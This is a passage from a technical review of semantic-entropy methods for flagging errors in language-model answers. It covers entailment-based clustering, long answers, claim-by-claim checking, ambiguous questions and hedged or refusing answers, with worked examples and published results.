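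Even 0.95 is generous. If a model knows 20 facts about someone and mentions a random ten in each biography, the chance that two biographies contain the same ten is less than one in 100,000. Nearly all the biographies would be in separate clusters, even if every one were true. For almost everyone the model described, discrete semantic entropy would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, however well the model knew them. Non-defeating entailment wouldn't help, because each biography in a pair has details the other lacks, so the correct label is neutral in both directions.

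Farquhar and colleagues noted a problem with regenerating a biography one sentence at a time. The new sentence might describe the person's family one time and their profession another. This variation reflects uncertainty about which fact to mention next, rather than about whether the fact is true.

### A few extra words are enough

The problem starts well before answers reach paragraph length. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) studied answers of a single phrase or sentence. For Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, the average length of the answers to a question had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of clusters. Question difficulty may explain some of this correlation, since a hard question could produce both longer answers and more disagreement. But once almost every answer has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is nearly constant and can't rank the questions.

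Nguyen and colleagues replaced the clusters with a score based on the similarity f between each pair of n answers:

$$SNNE(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(a_i,a_j)/\tau}$$

The constant τ, which is 1 by default, controls how much each answer's closest neighbours dominate the sum. A higher score means more uncertainty. Suppose each of ten answers is in its own cluster and has a similarity of 1 with itself. The score is −3.12 if every pair of different answers has a similarity of 0.8, and −2.62 if every pair has a similarity of 0.2. Discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 in both cases. The nearest-neighbour entropy in McCabe and colleagues' ranking is a score of this kind.

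The table gives average AUROCs over five question sets for three of the six models they tested.

| Model | Average answer length | Semantic entropy | SNNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.3 words | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 words | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4.9 words | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The gain is larger for the two models with longer answers, which would be expected if length were the problem. However, the comparison includes only three models, and they differ in other ways too.

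The grading method makes the result harder to interpret. An answer counted as correct if its word-overlap F1 score against the reference was at least 0.5. If the reference is one word, a four-word answer that contains it scores only 0.4 and is marked wrong. Longer answers could therefore be marked wrong for being wordy, and an uncertainty score that rises with length would look better because it predicts these failures.

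Nguyen and colleagues settled on ROUGE-L, a similarity measure that doesn't use an entailment model. It measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. They also tried DeBERTa's entailment scores on summaries and translations, where they did slightly worse than ROUGE-L. Here too, the measures of quality were themselves based on similarity to a reference text, which may have favoured word overlap. They did not test answers of several sentences, but suggest scoring each sentence separately and combining the results.

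### Long inputs for a classifier trained on short ones

The difficulties described so far would exist even with a perfect entailment model. Real models also have trouble with long texts because they were trained on short ones. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average premise in MNLI has 28 tokens and the average hypothesis has 13. Only about one hypothesis in ten has more than 20 tokens. The biographies in the 2024 experiment averaged 442 characters, or roughly 110 tokens, which is about four times the length of a typical premise and eight times that of a typical hypothesis.

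Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier on MNLI and four other collections of short pairs, then tested it on longer texts. It still worked on premises somewhat longer than those in its training data, but its performance dropped when they exceeded 400 tokens. One test was DocNLI, whose hypotheses average 99 tokens, about the length of a short biography. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its entailment labels that were correct with the share of true entailments it found, was 0.35. Random guessing scored 0.20, and a model of the same family trained on DocNLI itself scored 0.62. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the training data, and training on longer pairs could reduce it.

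Many classifiers also have a maximum input length, often 512 tokens, and programs usually cut off any text beyond it. The contracts in another of the tests averaged about 2,400 tokens, so truncation would remove roughly four-fifths of a typical contract. Truncation does less harm when the important material comes first, as it often does in news articles.

In some runs, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* sets a much lower limit, capping the whole encoded pair at 100 tokens and shortening the longer answer first. This probably does little harm to the short answers in those runs, but with two biographies of 110 tokens each, the classifier would receive only about 48 tokens of each. If both began with the same name and profession but later gave different dates of death, the dates might be cut off, and the classifier could label the pair as entailment in both directions.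 Comparing the full texts avoids this problem but tends to exaggerate small disagreements.

### Sentence-level models on whole documents

Researchers checking summaries faced a similar problem before anyone applied entailment models to sampled answers. A summary should contain only what its source document supports, so one can treat the document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Early attempts to do this with ordinary NLI models failed, with one reaching an accuracy of 52%, barely better than chance.

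Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to the mismatch between sentence-level training and document-level use. In their example, a document has four sentences and its summary has three, the last of which the document doesn't support. Given both texts whole, the classifier put the probability of entailment at 0.91. They then ran it on every pair of sentences, with the document's sentence as the premise:

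| Document sentence | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest value in each column measures how well the best-supporting sentence in the document supports the corresponding summary sentence. The third column shows the unsupported sentence that the classifier missed when it processed everything at once.

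The simpler version of *SummaC* averages the three highest values, which gives 0.67. Removing the bad sentence would raise the average to 0.985. A second version learns to combine all the values in a column, so it depends less on a single extreme one. On six collections of summaries, it had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, about five points better than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on good and bad summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

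The 0.91 in this example is a false entailment, whereas the arithmetic about ten claims implies too few entailments. Both can happen because a perfect classifier would separate most pairs of paragraphs over small differences, while a real one may overlook a difference when most of the text agrees. An entropy computed from the real classifier's labels could therefore be too high or too low.

Taking the highest score also has a weakness, because an unsupported claim is more likely to appear supported when there are more sentences to compare it with. If each irrelevant sentence had an independent 1% chance of a falsely high score, an unsupported claim would appear supported about 55% of the time in a document of 80 sentences and about 10% of the time in an answer of ten. Schuster and colleagues also point out that one sentence wrongly labelled as entailing a claim can hide another sentence that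 contradicts it.

Their partial remedy uses the classifier in two passes. The first pass finds the sentences that most strongly entail the hypothesis and those that most strongly contradict it. The program then joins these sentences into a short premise and runs the classifier again. This second pass lets the classifier weigh conflicting sentences against each other, but it can't recover a sentence the first pass left out.

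The same methods could compare two sampled answers, but they would still need a rule for combining the sentence scores. Suppose one answer supports nine of the ten sentences in another with a probability of 0.98 each, and the tenth scores 0.02. The mean is 0.88, which makes the answers look nearly equivalent even if the tenth sentence contains the only dangerous mistake. The minimum is 0.02, which marks them as different. Schuster and colleagues considered both ways of scoring a long hypothesis. Taking the minimum is in effect strict entailment again, so two accurate paragraphs with different details would still fail to match.

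The number of classifier runs also grows quickly. Ten answers of ten sentences each form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair requires 100 sentence comparisons, so one question takes 9,000 runs.

### Checking a biography one claim at a time

Farquhar and colleagues avoided the need for a combined score by measuring uncertainty about each claim. They randomly chose 21 people from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, all notable enough to have a page but without extensive coverage elsewhere, and had GPT-4 write a paragraph about each. The researchers checked all 150 claims in the paragraphs by hand and found that 45 were false. With seven claims in a typical paragraph and 30% of claims false, only about 8% of paragraphs would be entirely correct if the errors were independent, so a verdict on the whole paragraph would be of little use.

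Suppose one paragraph says that a botanist was born in Bristol in 1931. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the factual claims in the paragraph, each as a separate sentence. One of them is that the botanist was born in Bristol in 1931.
2. A language model receives the text so far and the claim, and writes three questions that the claim might answer, such as "In which city was the botanist born?" The program runs this prompt twice to get six questions. The prompt rules out yes-or-no questions and asks the model not to reveal the facts in the claim.
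3. GPT-4 answers each question three times in as few words as possible. It sees the part of the biography that comes before the claim, but not the claim itself. The answers might be "Bristol", "Bristol" and "Bath".
4. DeBERTa compares these answers with one another and with the original claim, and the program puts the four texts into clusters. Here the claim and the two "Bristol" answers form one cluster and "Bath" forms another, so the discrete semantic entropy is 0.56.
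5. The program averages the entropies for the six questions to get the claim's uncertainty score.

Four texts can form only five combinations of cluster sizes, with entropies of 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39. Averaging over six questions makes the scores less coarse. Refusals, which were common with GPT-4, are handled by a special rule. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program gives the question the maximum entropy.

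Including the original claim among the texts makes the score depend on the biography's content. Three answers of "Bath" would otherwise have an entropy of 0, even though they contradict the claim about Bristol. Including the claim raises the entropy to 0.56, the same score as in the example above, where two of the three answers supported the claim. The scores match because entropy measures how the four texts divide, regardless of which group contains the claim. The share of new answers that agree with the claim would distinguish the two cases, since it is zero here and two-thirds in the earlier example.

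The method takes 20 language model calls per claim, two to write the questions and 18 to answer them. For a paragraph with seven claims, that is about 140 calls, plus one to extract the claims.

### Why DeBERTa and a looser rule

Farquhar and colleagues switched from GPT-3.5 to DeBERTa for the biographies because DeBERTa gave a higher AUROC on training data than the alternatives. This didn't surprise them, because both the claims and the new answers are fairly short. The 150 claims come from about 9,300 characters of biography, or around 62 characters (15 tokens) per claim, which is close to the average length of an MNLI hypothesis.

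DeBERTa missed slightly more true entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did, so the paper used the looser non-defeating rule to compensate. That rule also suits the format, because the claim about the botanist includes a year and "Bristol" doesn't. The strict rule would separate them, as it did with the two answers about Darwin.

### The difficulty of writing good questions

Writing the questions was the main source of error in the procedure. Some questions didn't target the claim well, and some sets missed an obvious part of it. Running the prompt twice improved coverage.

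A badly chosen question can make the entropy score too high or too low. "What did the botanist achieve?" has many correct answers, so it would produce high entropy even if the claim were true. A question about her nationality might produce the same answer every time, so that a false claim about her birthplace gets a low score.

Averaging can also hide an error that only one question tests. Suppose a claim gives the wrong year of birth, and only one of its six questions asks about the year. If that question has the maximum entropy of 1.39 and the other five have 0, the claim's score is 0.23. A true claim scores 0.28 if three of its questions each get one answer that disagrees with the rest, so it looks less certain than the false one. Taking the highest entropy instead of the average would fix this case, but every claim's score would then depend on its worst question.

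Even so, the method worked better than two simpler ones. One baseline asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The other, adapted from a method called P(True), also showed GPT-4 some of its new answers before asking. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than both. It was also better at choosing which claims to discard when a user discarded only a few, but once the most doubtful 20% were gone, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

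The experiment has only 45 false claims and 105 true ones, so an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.08. The real margin is probably larger, because claims about the same person aren't independent.

### Linking each claim to whole answers

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) checks claims without writing any questions. The language model first writes its most probable answer, which GPT-5-mini splits into claims. The language model then writes ten more long answers to the same prompt. GPT-5-mini checks whether each new answer supports each claim, and the program links each claim to the answers that support it. A claim is likely to be true if most of the answers support it, and more doubtful if only one does.

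The resulting graph has answers on one side and claims on the other. *SeSE* groups its points into a tree and uses the links along a claim's path in the tree to calculate the claim's uncertainty. If the tree has one level, the graph has E links, and d answers support a claim, the printed formula gives

$$-\frac{d}{2E}\log_2\frac{d}{2E}$$

Zhao and colleagues interpret a low score as strong support, but their formula seems to give low scores to claims with weak support. Suppose there are ten answers and three claims, and all ten answers support the first claim, five support the second and one supports the third. That makes 16 links between answers and claims, and the claims score 0.52, 0.42 and 0.16, so the claim with the least support looks the most certain. A deeper tree adds other terms, but a claim without any support has no links, so its own term is 0. The method's AUROCs are far above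 0.5, so the program presumably uses another form of the score or reverses the order.

*SeSE* tests its method on 7,407 claims about people and other subjects with Wikipedia pages. About 28% of DeepSeek-V3.1's claims and 25% of Gemini 3 Flash's were false. The table compares the method's AUROC with those of P(True) and discrete semantic entropy, both adapted to long answers.

| Answering model | Dataset | P(True) | Discrete semantic entropy | SeSE |
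|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | FActScore | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | PopQA | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | FActScore | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | PopQA | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

*SeSE* was best in all four cases, beating semantic entropy by one to six points. Both methods used the same judge, GPT-5-mini, so the difference doesn't come from better entailment labels. Semantic entropy again beat P(True), this time on many more claims and with newer models, which lends support to the earlier biography experiment.

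More samples did not always help, and results were best with nine or ten long answers. Zhao and colleagues think larger samples include more improbable content, which weakens the links to the original claims.

### Why the judges ranked differently

Zhao and colleagues also compared several judges on Gemini's answers to PopQA. DeBERTa did poorly, as did BERTScore, which had also failed at grading answers. GPT-5-mini did much better than either, and the larger GPT-5 was not notably better than GPT-5-mini. The paper shows the scores in a chart without stating the gaps between them, so the ranking is more reliable than any exact margin. An earlier version of the paper reports the same ranking for answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

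This is compatible with the biography experiment, where DeBERTa was the preferred judge, because the judges had different tasks. In the biography experiment, DeBERTa compared a one-sentence claim with an answer of a few words. In *SeSE*, the judge has to find support for a claim somewhere in a long answer. The relevant sentence may contain only a pronoun where the claim has a name, and most of the other sentences are about something else. Training on MNLI gives a model little practice at this.

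*SeSE* uses both kinds of judge in this way. In experiments with one-sentence answers, it builds its graphs from the probabilities of a large DeBERTa-v3 model, and it uses GPT-5-mini only for long answers.

The studies also differ in ways unrelated to length. In 2024, DeBERTa was compared with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than GPT-5-mini. *SeSE* requires the long answer to entail the claim, while the biography experiment accepted entailment in either direction. GPT-5-mini might therefore also beat DeBERTa on the short comparisons.

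To test whether length is the cause, one could give DeBERTa each sentence of the long answer separately, as *SummaC* does, and take the highest entailment probability. If this removed most of DeBERTa's disadvantage, length would be the main explanation. With 20 claims and ten answers of eight sentences each, the test would need 1,600 classifier runs per prompt, compared with 200 calls to GPT-5-mini.

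### Silence and contradiction

The two methods treat missing information differently. *SeSE* draws a link only if an answer supports the claim, so it doesn't distinguish an answer that contradicts the claim from one that doesn't mention the subject. Suppose three of ten biographies give 1931 as the botanist's year of birth. The other seven might give different years, or they might leave the year out. The claim gets three links either way, although the first case is much stronger evidence of an error.

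This puts true but minor details at a disadvantage. A model may be able to say correctly where someone went to school but rarely include it. The biography experiment avoids this by asking about the school directly, so every answer should bear on the claim. However, its results depend on the quality of the questions, while *SeSE* doesn't need questions.

With a judge that chooses among entailment, neutral and contradiction, the program could combine some of the advantages by measuring agreement only among the answers that address the claim, and using a direct question when too few of them do. That would keep the number of questions small, but the program would need a rule for how many relevant answers are enough.

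### What splitting loses

Scores for separate claims are not enough to determine how likely the whole paragraph is to be correct. Suppose ten claims each have a 95% chance of being true. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If the errors always occur together, it is 95%, and if no two ever occur together, it is 50%. Errors in a biography often occur together, for example when a model confuses two people with the same name.

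The biography method can even hide such an error. GPT-4 is given the preceding text when it answers the questions, so an early mistake can affect later answers. If the text has already described a botanist as a surgeon, GPT-4 may name the same hospital each time it is asked where she worked, and the false claim about the hospital would get a low uncertainty score. Leaving out the preceding text would reduce this effect but make some questions unclear.

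Splitting also can't detect an omission, because there is no claim to check. A paragraph about a drug might contain ten true statements and fail to mention that the drug is dangerous with alcohol. If most of the resampled answers include the warning, a program could detect the omission by extracting their claims and looking for any that the original lacks. It would also find many harmless omissions, like the ten facts that each biography in the earlier example leaves out, so it would still need a way to judge which omissions matter.

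Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the connections between them. "The council closed the bridge because inspectors found cracks" might become one claim about the closure and another about the cracks. Both could be true even if the council had closed the bridge to save money. A third claim giving the reason for the closure would preserve the connection. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with how GPT-4 split every biography in their dataset, but short biographies consist mostly of separate facts, so they are an easier test than an argument or a medical explanation would be.

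Splitting the supporting text also loses entailments that depend on more than one sentence. In "Ana was born in Lyon. Her brother Luc was born in the same city," neither sentence alone entails that Luc was born in Lyon. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that checking one sentence at a time doesn't directly handle such inferences, though they saw little sign of this problem in their data, where most sentences made sense alone. *SeSE* splits only the answer it is checking and leaves the other answers whole, so its judge can combine the two sentences about Ana and Luc.

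## Ambiguous questions, differing precision and hedged answers

Farquhar and colleagues describe a question on which semantic entropy raised a false alarm. They asked Llama 2 Chat when BSkyB, a British satellite broadcaster, launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, one gives the year 1998 and two give the date 1 October 1998. The date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the date, so strict bidirectional entailment puts the answers in two clusters. Their discrete semantic entropy is

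$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.366 + 0.270 \approx 0.64$$

Semantic entropy flagged the question as a likely error, while the entropy of the wording did not. The entailment labels that split the answers were correct, so semantic entropy would have flagged the question even with a better classifier. Farquhar and colleagues call the clustering overly sensitive here, but add that separating an answer that gives the day from one that gives only the year would be right in some contexts.

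### What the looser rule lets in

Non-defeating entailment merges the three answers into one cluster because the date entails the year and no two answers contradict each other. The entropy falls to 0, which suits someone who only wants to know roughly when the service began.

Now suppose a fourth answer is 3 October 1998. It contradicts 1 October but also entails 1998, so the result depends on the order of the answers, as it did with Chejarla's dates. If the year comes first, the entropy is 0 even though the model has given two different days. The entropy is 0.56 if 1 October comes first and 0.69 if 3 October does.

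A program can keep contradictory answers apart by comparing each new answer with every member of a cluster instead of one representative. But the clusters can still depend on the order of the answers. Suppose four answers give only the year 1998, five give 1 October and one gives 3 October. The four vague answers join whichever date came first, so the clusters hold either nine answers and one, with an entropy of 0.33, or five and five, with an entropy of 0.69. The check also works only if the classifier detects the contradiction, and Lamb and colleagues found that entailment models tend to match dates that are close together.

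### Four reasons why answers differ

Differing precision is one of several reasons a model's answers can fall into different clusters without any of them being wrong. The table gives the labels a perfect entailment model would return in each case.

| Why the answers differ | Example | Correct labels | What a user usually wants | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing precision | "1998" and "1 October 1998" | Entailment one way, neutral the other | Either, if it is precise enough | The matching rule |
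| The question has several readings | "Granite" and "mafic rocks" as the commonest rock in Earth's crust | Contradiction, unless the answers state their readings | The answer to the reading they had in mind | The question |
| The question has several right answers | Two animals that live in the desert | Neutral both ways | Any one of them | Neither the labels nor the clusters, but the use of entropy as a sign of error |
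| Hedges and refusals | "I don't know" and "I can't say" | Entailment both ways, and neutral towards any real answer | To learn that the model is unsure | The entailment model if it splits them, the score if it doesn't |

The rock question comes from AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions in which annotators listed the plausible readings of each question and answered each reading. Mafic rocks dominate the oceanic crust and granite dominates the continental crust, so each answer is right for a different reading.

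### Unclear questions and questions with several right answers

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares these two cases using 539 matched sets of three questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another has several acceptable answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third omits a necessary detail, so no reading is more defensible than the others and the only correct response is to ask for clarification. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators accepted, edited or rejected each one.

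The experiment tested 16 uncertainty scores on five language models, including GPT-4.1. It measured how well each score chose which answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is a perfect choice. These are the averages over the five models for some of the scores:

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
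|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Entropy of the wording | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| $U_{EigV}$ | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Number of clusters | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

On average, every score did worse when a model's ignorance was not the only reason for uncertainty. Semantic entropy performed almost the same as the entropy of the wording throughout, so grouping answers by meaning made almost no difference to these averages. The drops varied across models, and with Qwen-2.5-14B, seven of the 16 scores did slightly better on questions with several right answers.

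Questions with several right answers make the uncertainty scores too high, as they would in POTATO. A model that gives each of N right answers equally often has a semantic entropy of ln N, even though every answer is right. Unclear questions make the scores too low. The models rarely asked what the user meant. They stuck to one reading, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. A better entailment model can't help with this, because the sampled answers do agree.

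*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) found much the same with AmbigQA, whose ambiguities arose naturally. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy and the number of clusters each distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54. A simple classifier trained on the language model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about ambiguity that does not show up as disagreement between the model's answers, although the classifier may also have picked up on topics that tend to produce ambiguous questions.

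Ambiguity also makes semantic entropy less useful for finding errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the error rate rose with entropy on clear questions but was similar at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones. When they gave an error predictor information about which questions were ambiguous, some uncertainty scores improved by more than ten points on the rejection measure used above. They estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are underspecified, so the problem isn't confined to datasets built to be ambiguous. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues that disagreement among samples is guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the question itself leaves no uncertainty about the answer.

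### Hedges and refusals

A hedge weakens what an answer asserts, and a refusal asserts nothing about the subject. Entailment compares assertions, so these answers leave it little to compare. The entropy measures whether the answers agree. If ten answers all say "possibly in 1998", each entails the others and the entropy is 0, the same as for ten answers that state the year without a hedge.

Refusals can raise or lower the entropy score. Differently worded refusals sometimes end up in separate clusters, as in the audit by Lamb and colleagues, which raises the entropy. Ten identical refusals share a cluster and get the lowest possible score, although each is an explicit statement that the model can't answer.

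Farquhar and colleagues met this problem with GPT-4's biographies, but seldom with Llama 2, Falcon or Mistral. Their rule for refusals matches only "not available", "not provided", "unknown" and "unclear", so it misses "I don't know". Three answers of "unknown" would give the maximum entropy of 1.39, while three answers of "I don't know" would form one cluster beside the original claim and give 0.56. A longer list would catch more refusals but might also catch real answers, such as "The Tomb of the Unknown Soldier".

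GPT-4 tended to give long, heavily hedged answers unless told otherwise, so the researchers asked it to use as few words as possible. Short answers are easier to compare, but the instruction removes doubts that the model might have expressed. A program could instead ask for the answer and the level of doubt separately, compare only the answers, and report the share of refusals as a second figure.

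### Counting compatible answers together

Dong and colleagues address differing precision directly in their July 2026 method, which passes the probability of general answers to the more specific ones that entail them. Call a cluster a root if no other cluster entails it. Writing R(r) for the set made up of root r and every cluster it entails, the score is

$$p(r) = \frac{\sum_{c\in R(r)} p(c)}{\sum_{r'}\sum_{c\in R(r')} p(c)}, \qquad LGU = (1+I)\Bigl(-\sum_{r} p(r)\ln p(r)\Bigr)$$

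where I is the share of pairs of roots that contradict each other.

For the three BSkyB answers, 1 October 1998 is the only root and receives all the probability, so the score is 0. If one of four answers is 3 October, there are two roots. 1 October receives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and 3 October receives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because the answer giving only the year counts towards both. Dividing by the total of 1.25 gives 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.67. The roots contradict each other, so I is 1 and the final score is 1.35. The order of the answers does not affect the score in this example, and the method avoids the false agreement that the non-defeating rule can produce.

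In one example, a model names five different actors when asked who plays Ducky in the television series *NCIS*. The semantic entropy is 0.61 and the new score is 1.23. The score should be higher here because all the answers conflict. In another example, the model phrases the same answer in several ways, including "Apollo" and "the god of prophecy, apollo". The semantic entropy is 0.17 and the new score is 0.

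We can see which part of the method helps by averaging the published AUROCs over the eight language models. The figures below are for the versions that count answers and don't need token probabilities.

| Dataset | Discrete semantic entropy | After passing probability to the roots | After adding the penalty for contradiction | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.858 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.871 |
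| SQuAD | 0.675 | 0.689 | 0.725 | 0.741 |
| BioASQ | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
| Natural Questions | 0.732 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.772 |

Counting compatible answers together helps on all four datasets, by 0.004 to 0.022. On SQuAD, where the method gains the most, the penalty for contradiction contributes far more than this grouping. Dong and colleagues attribute their gains to logical structure because the gains tend to be larger where more questions have one-way entailments among their answers (a correlation of 0.57). But SQuAD has the highest share of such questions, 93%, so part of that correlation probably reflects the contradiction penalty instead.

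Kernel Language Entropy, which gives partial credit for one-way entailment, does better still, with the best AUROC in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset. When token probabilities are available, the new method has the best average rank, but most of the differences in AUROC are smaller than the 95% intervals, which are about 0.05 either way. Dong and colleagues say that their score never does worse than semantic entropy, but their results contradict this. With Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, the discrete version scored 0.858, against 0.862 for semantic entropy.

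If a question has several right answers, such as "camel" and "scorpion", the method leaves the entropy unchanged, because neither answer entails the other and both are roots. If the classifier wrongly labels them a contradiction, the score doubles. Hedging can make the score too low. If half the answers are "in 1998" and half are "in 1999", the score is 1.39. If they are "perhaps in 1998" and "perhaps in 1999", both can be true, so the contradiction penalty disappears and the score drops to 0.69, even though the model has expressed more doubt.

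### Separating an unclear question from an unsure model

The method in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, from November 2026, asks how much the uncertainty would shrink if the user explained the question. A generator rewrites the question several times, each time resolving any ambiguity it finds in some plausible way, and the language model answers every version. For a single model and K versions, let $q_k$ be the distribution of its answers over meanings for version k, and $\bar q$ the average of these distributions. Writing H for entropy,

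$$H(\bar q) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(q_k)}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(q_k)}_{\text{specification}}$$

Suppose the generator rewrites the rock question five times, three times about continental crust and twice about oceanic crust. If the model always answers granite for continental crust and mafic rocks for oceanic crust, each $q_k$ has an entropy of 0, but their average, 60% granite and 40% mafic rocks, has an entropy of 0.67. All of the uncertainty is then specification uncertainty, and the program should ask the user which crust they mean. If the model instead gives the same 60–40 mixture for every version, the total is again 0.67, but all of it is residual and clarification wouldn't help. With several models, a further term measures how far the models disagree.

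In the main text experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications per input, and every model in an ensemble gave ten sampled answers for each clarification. One ensemble consisted of five copies of Gemma-4-E4B, each fine-tuned on the same AmbigQA questions in a different order. This ensemble gave 250 answers per question, which the program grouped by the strict rule. The tests covered 1,971 AmbigQA questions, of which 1,141 were ambiguous, and 1,000 passages with questions from the CoQAR dataset. Each passage was used both in its original form and with the sentences containing the answer removed. The table gives the AUROCs for the Gemma-4-E4B ensemble.

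| Task | Data | Specification part | Residual part | Total entropy without clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unclear input | AmbigQA | 0.668 | 0.507 | 0.487 |
| Detecting unclear input | CoQAR | 0.771 | 0.576 | 0.761 |
| Detecting wrong answers | AmbigQA, clear questions only | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.836 |
| Detecting wrong answers | CoQAR, intact passages only | 0.660 | 0.754 | 0.781 |

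On AmbigQA, ordinary entropy is useless for finding ambiguous questions, while the specification part finds some of them. An ensemble of four different models did less well, at 0.602. When a passage lacks the answer, ordinary entropy rises even without the clarifications, so they add little. Ordinary entropy detects wrong answers better than either part and takes much less computation. The decomposition is therefore more useful for deciding whether to ask the user a question than for deciding whether to trust an answer.

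The clarifications may also hint at the answers. Averaging the answers over the rewritten questions raised the ensemble's accuracy from 27.7% to 37.4% on ambiguous AmbigQA questions, but also from 28.9% to 38.1% on clear ones, which should have needed no clarification. GPT-5.6 Luna had instructions to ground its additions in real-world facts, and some of these facts probably pointed to the answer. Averaging over five versions of a question may also have improved accuracy. If the generator adds different facts to a clear question each time, the answers will vary between versions and the question will look ambiguous.

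The BSkyB question shows how this method handles answers of differing precision. The AmbigQA prompt has the generator treat "when" as possibly unclear between a year and a date. If three clarifications specify the date and two the year, a model that knows the launch date will answer all five correctly. The strict rule still puts the date and the year in different clusters, which makes the specification part 0.67. The program would then suggest asking the user which they want, although the full date answers both versions. Passing the year's probability to the date, as Dong and colleagues do, would prevent this unnecessary question.

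### Whether equivalence needs a purpose

Dong and colleagues define sameness of meaning without reference to what anyone wants to know. They call two answers equivalent if, in every situation compatible with the question, one is true exactly when the other is. By that definition, "1998" and "1 October 1998" are different answers, whoever is asking. The definition is clear and transitive, but under it every difference counts, including those the person asking would ignore.

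Farquhar and colleagues require answers to mean the same thing in context. They note that theories of meaning are contested, but that many of the difficulties can be set aside for a specific use. Their procedure, however, takes only the text of the question as context, and the word "when" doesn't specify how precise the answer should be. A historian drawing up a timeline by year could treat 1 October and 3 October 1998 as the same answer, even though they contradict each other. A lawyer checking whether a contract began on the launch date would need to distinguish them, and would find "1998" too vague to use. Strict matching is therefore wrong for the historian, while the non-defeating rule is wrong for the lawyer and suits the historian only when the sample happens to include the vague answer.

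A user's purpose can be stated as a list of outcomes that the user would treat differently, which are years for the historian and days for the lawyer. Two answers then match if they identify the same outcome. This relation is again transitive, so the order of the answers no longer matters. Answers that don't identify a single outcome need a separate category, which for the lawyer would include "1998", "in the autumn", "1998 or 1999" and "I don't know". For a question with several right answers, the user may care only whether an answer is acceptable, but a program that could check this would have little need for an uncertainty score.

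An entailment model suits this approach well because the approach needs entailment in only one direction. The program would write each candidate outcome as a hypothesis, such as "BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998", and use each sampled answer as a premise. Both October dates and the bare year entail that hypothesis. If the hypotheses are about days, the bare year entails none of them and goes into the separate category. A language-model judge could do the same if its prompt specified which differences matter. Neither method has a published test on questions like these, and the program would need a source of candidate outcomes, the simplest being the sampled answers themselves.

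A general monitoring program seldom knows why someone is asking a question, and applying either a strict or a loose rule means assuming a purpose without stating it. Dividing uncertainty into specification and residual uncertainty also requires a model of what users might mean. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* shows that questions and answers alone cannot determine this division, because the same spread of answers could come from a clear question with an unpredictable answer or from an unclear question whose every reading has a definite answer. NLI annotators may also disagree in some cases because they imagined different reasons for comparing the two sentences.

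When the purpose is unknown, the program can at least show the user how the answers differ. A summary such as "All three answers give 1998, and two give 1 October" is more informative than an entropy of 0.64, and it lets the historian and the lawyer each draw the right conclusion.
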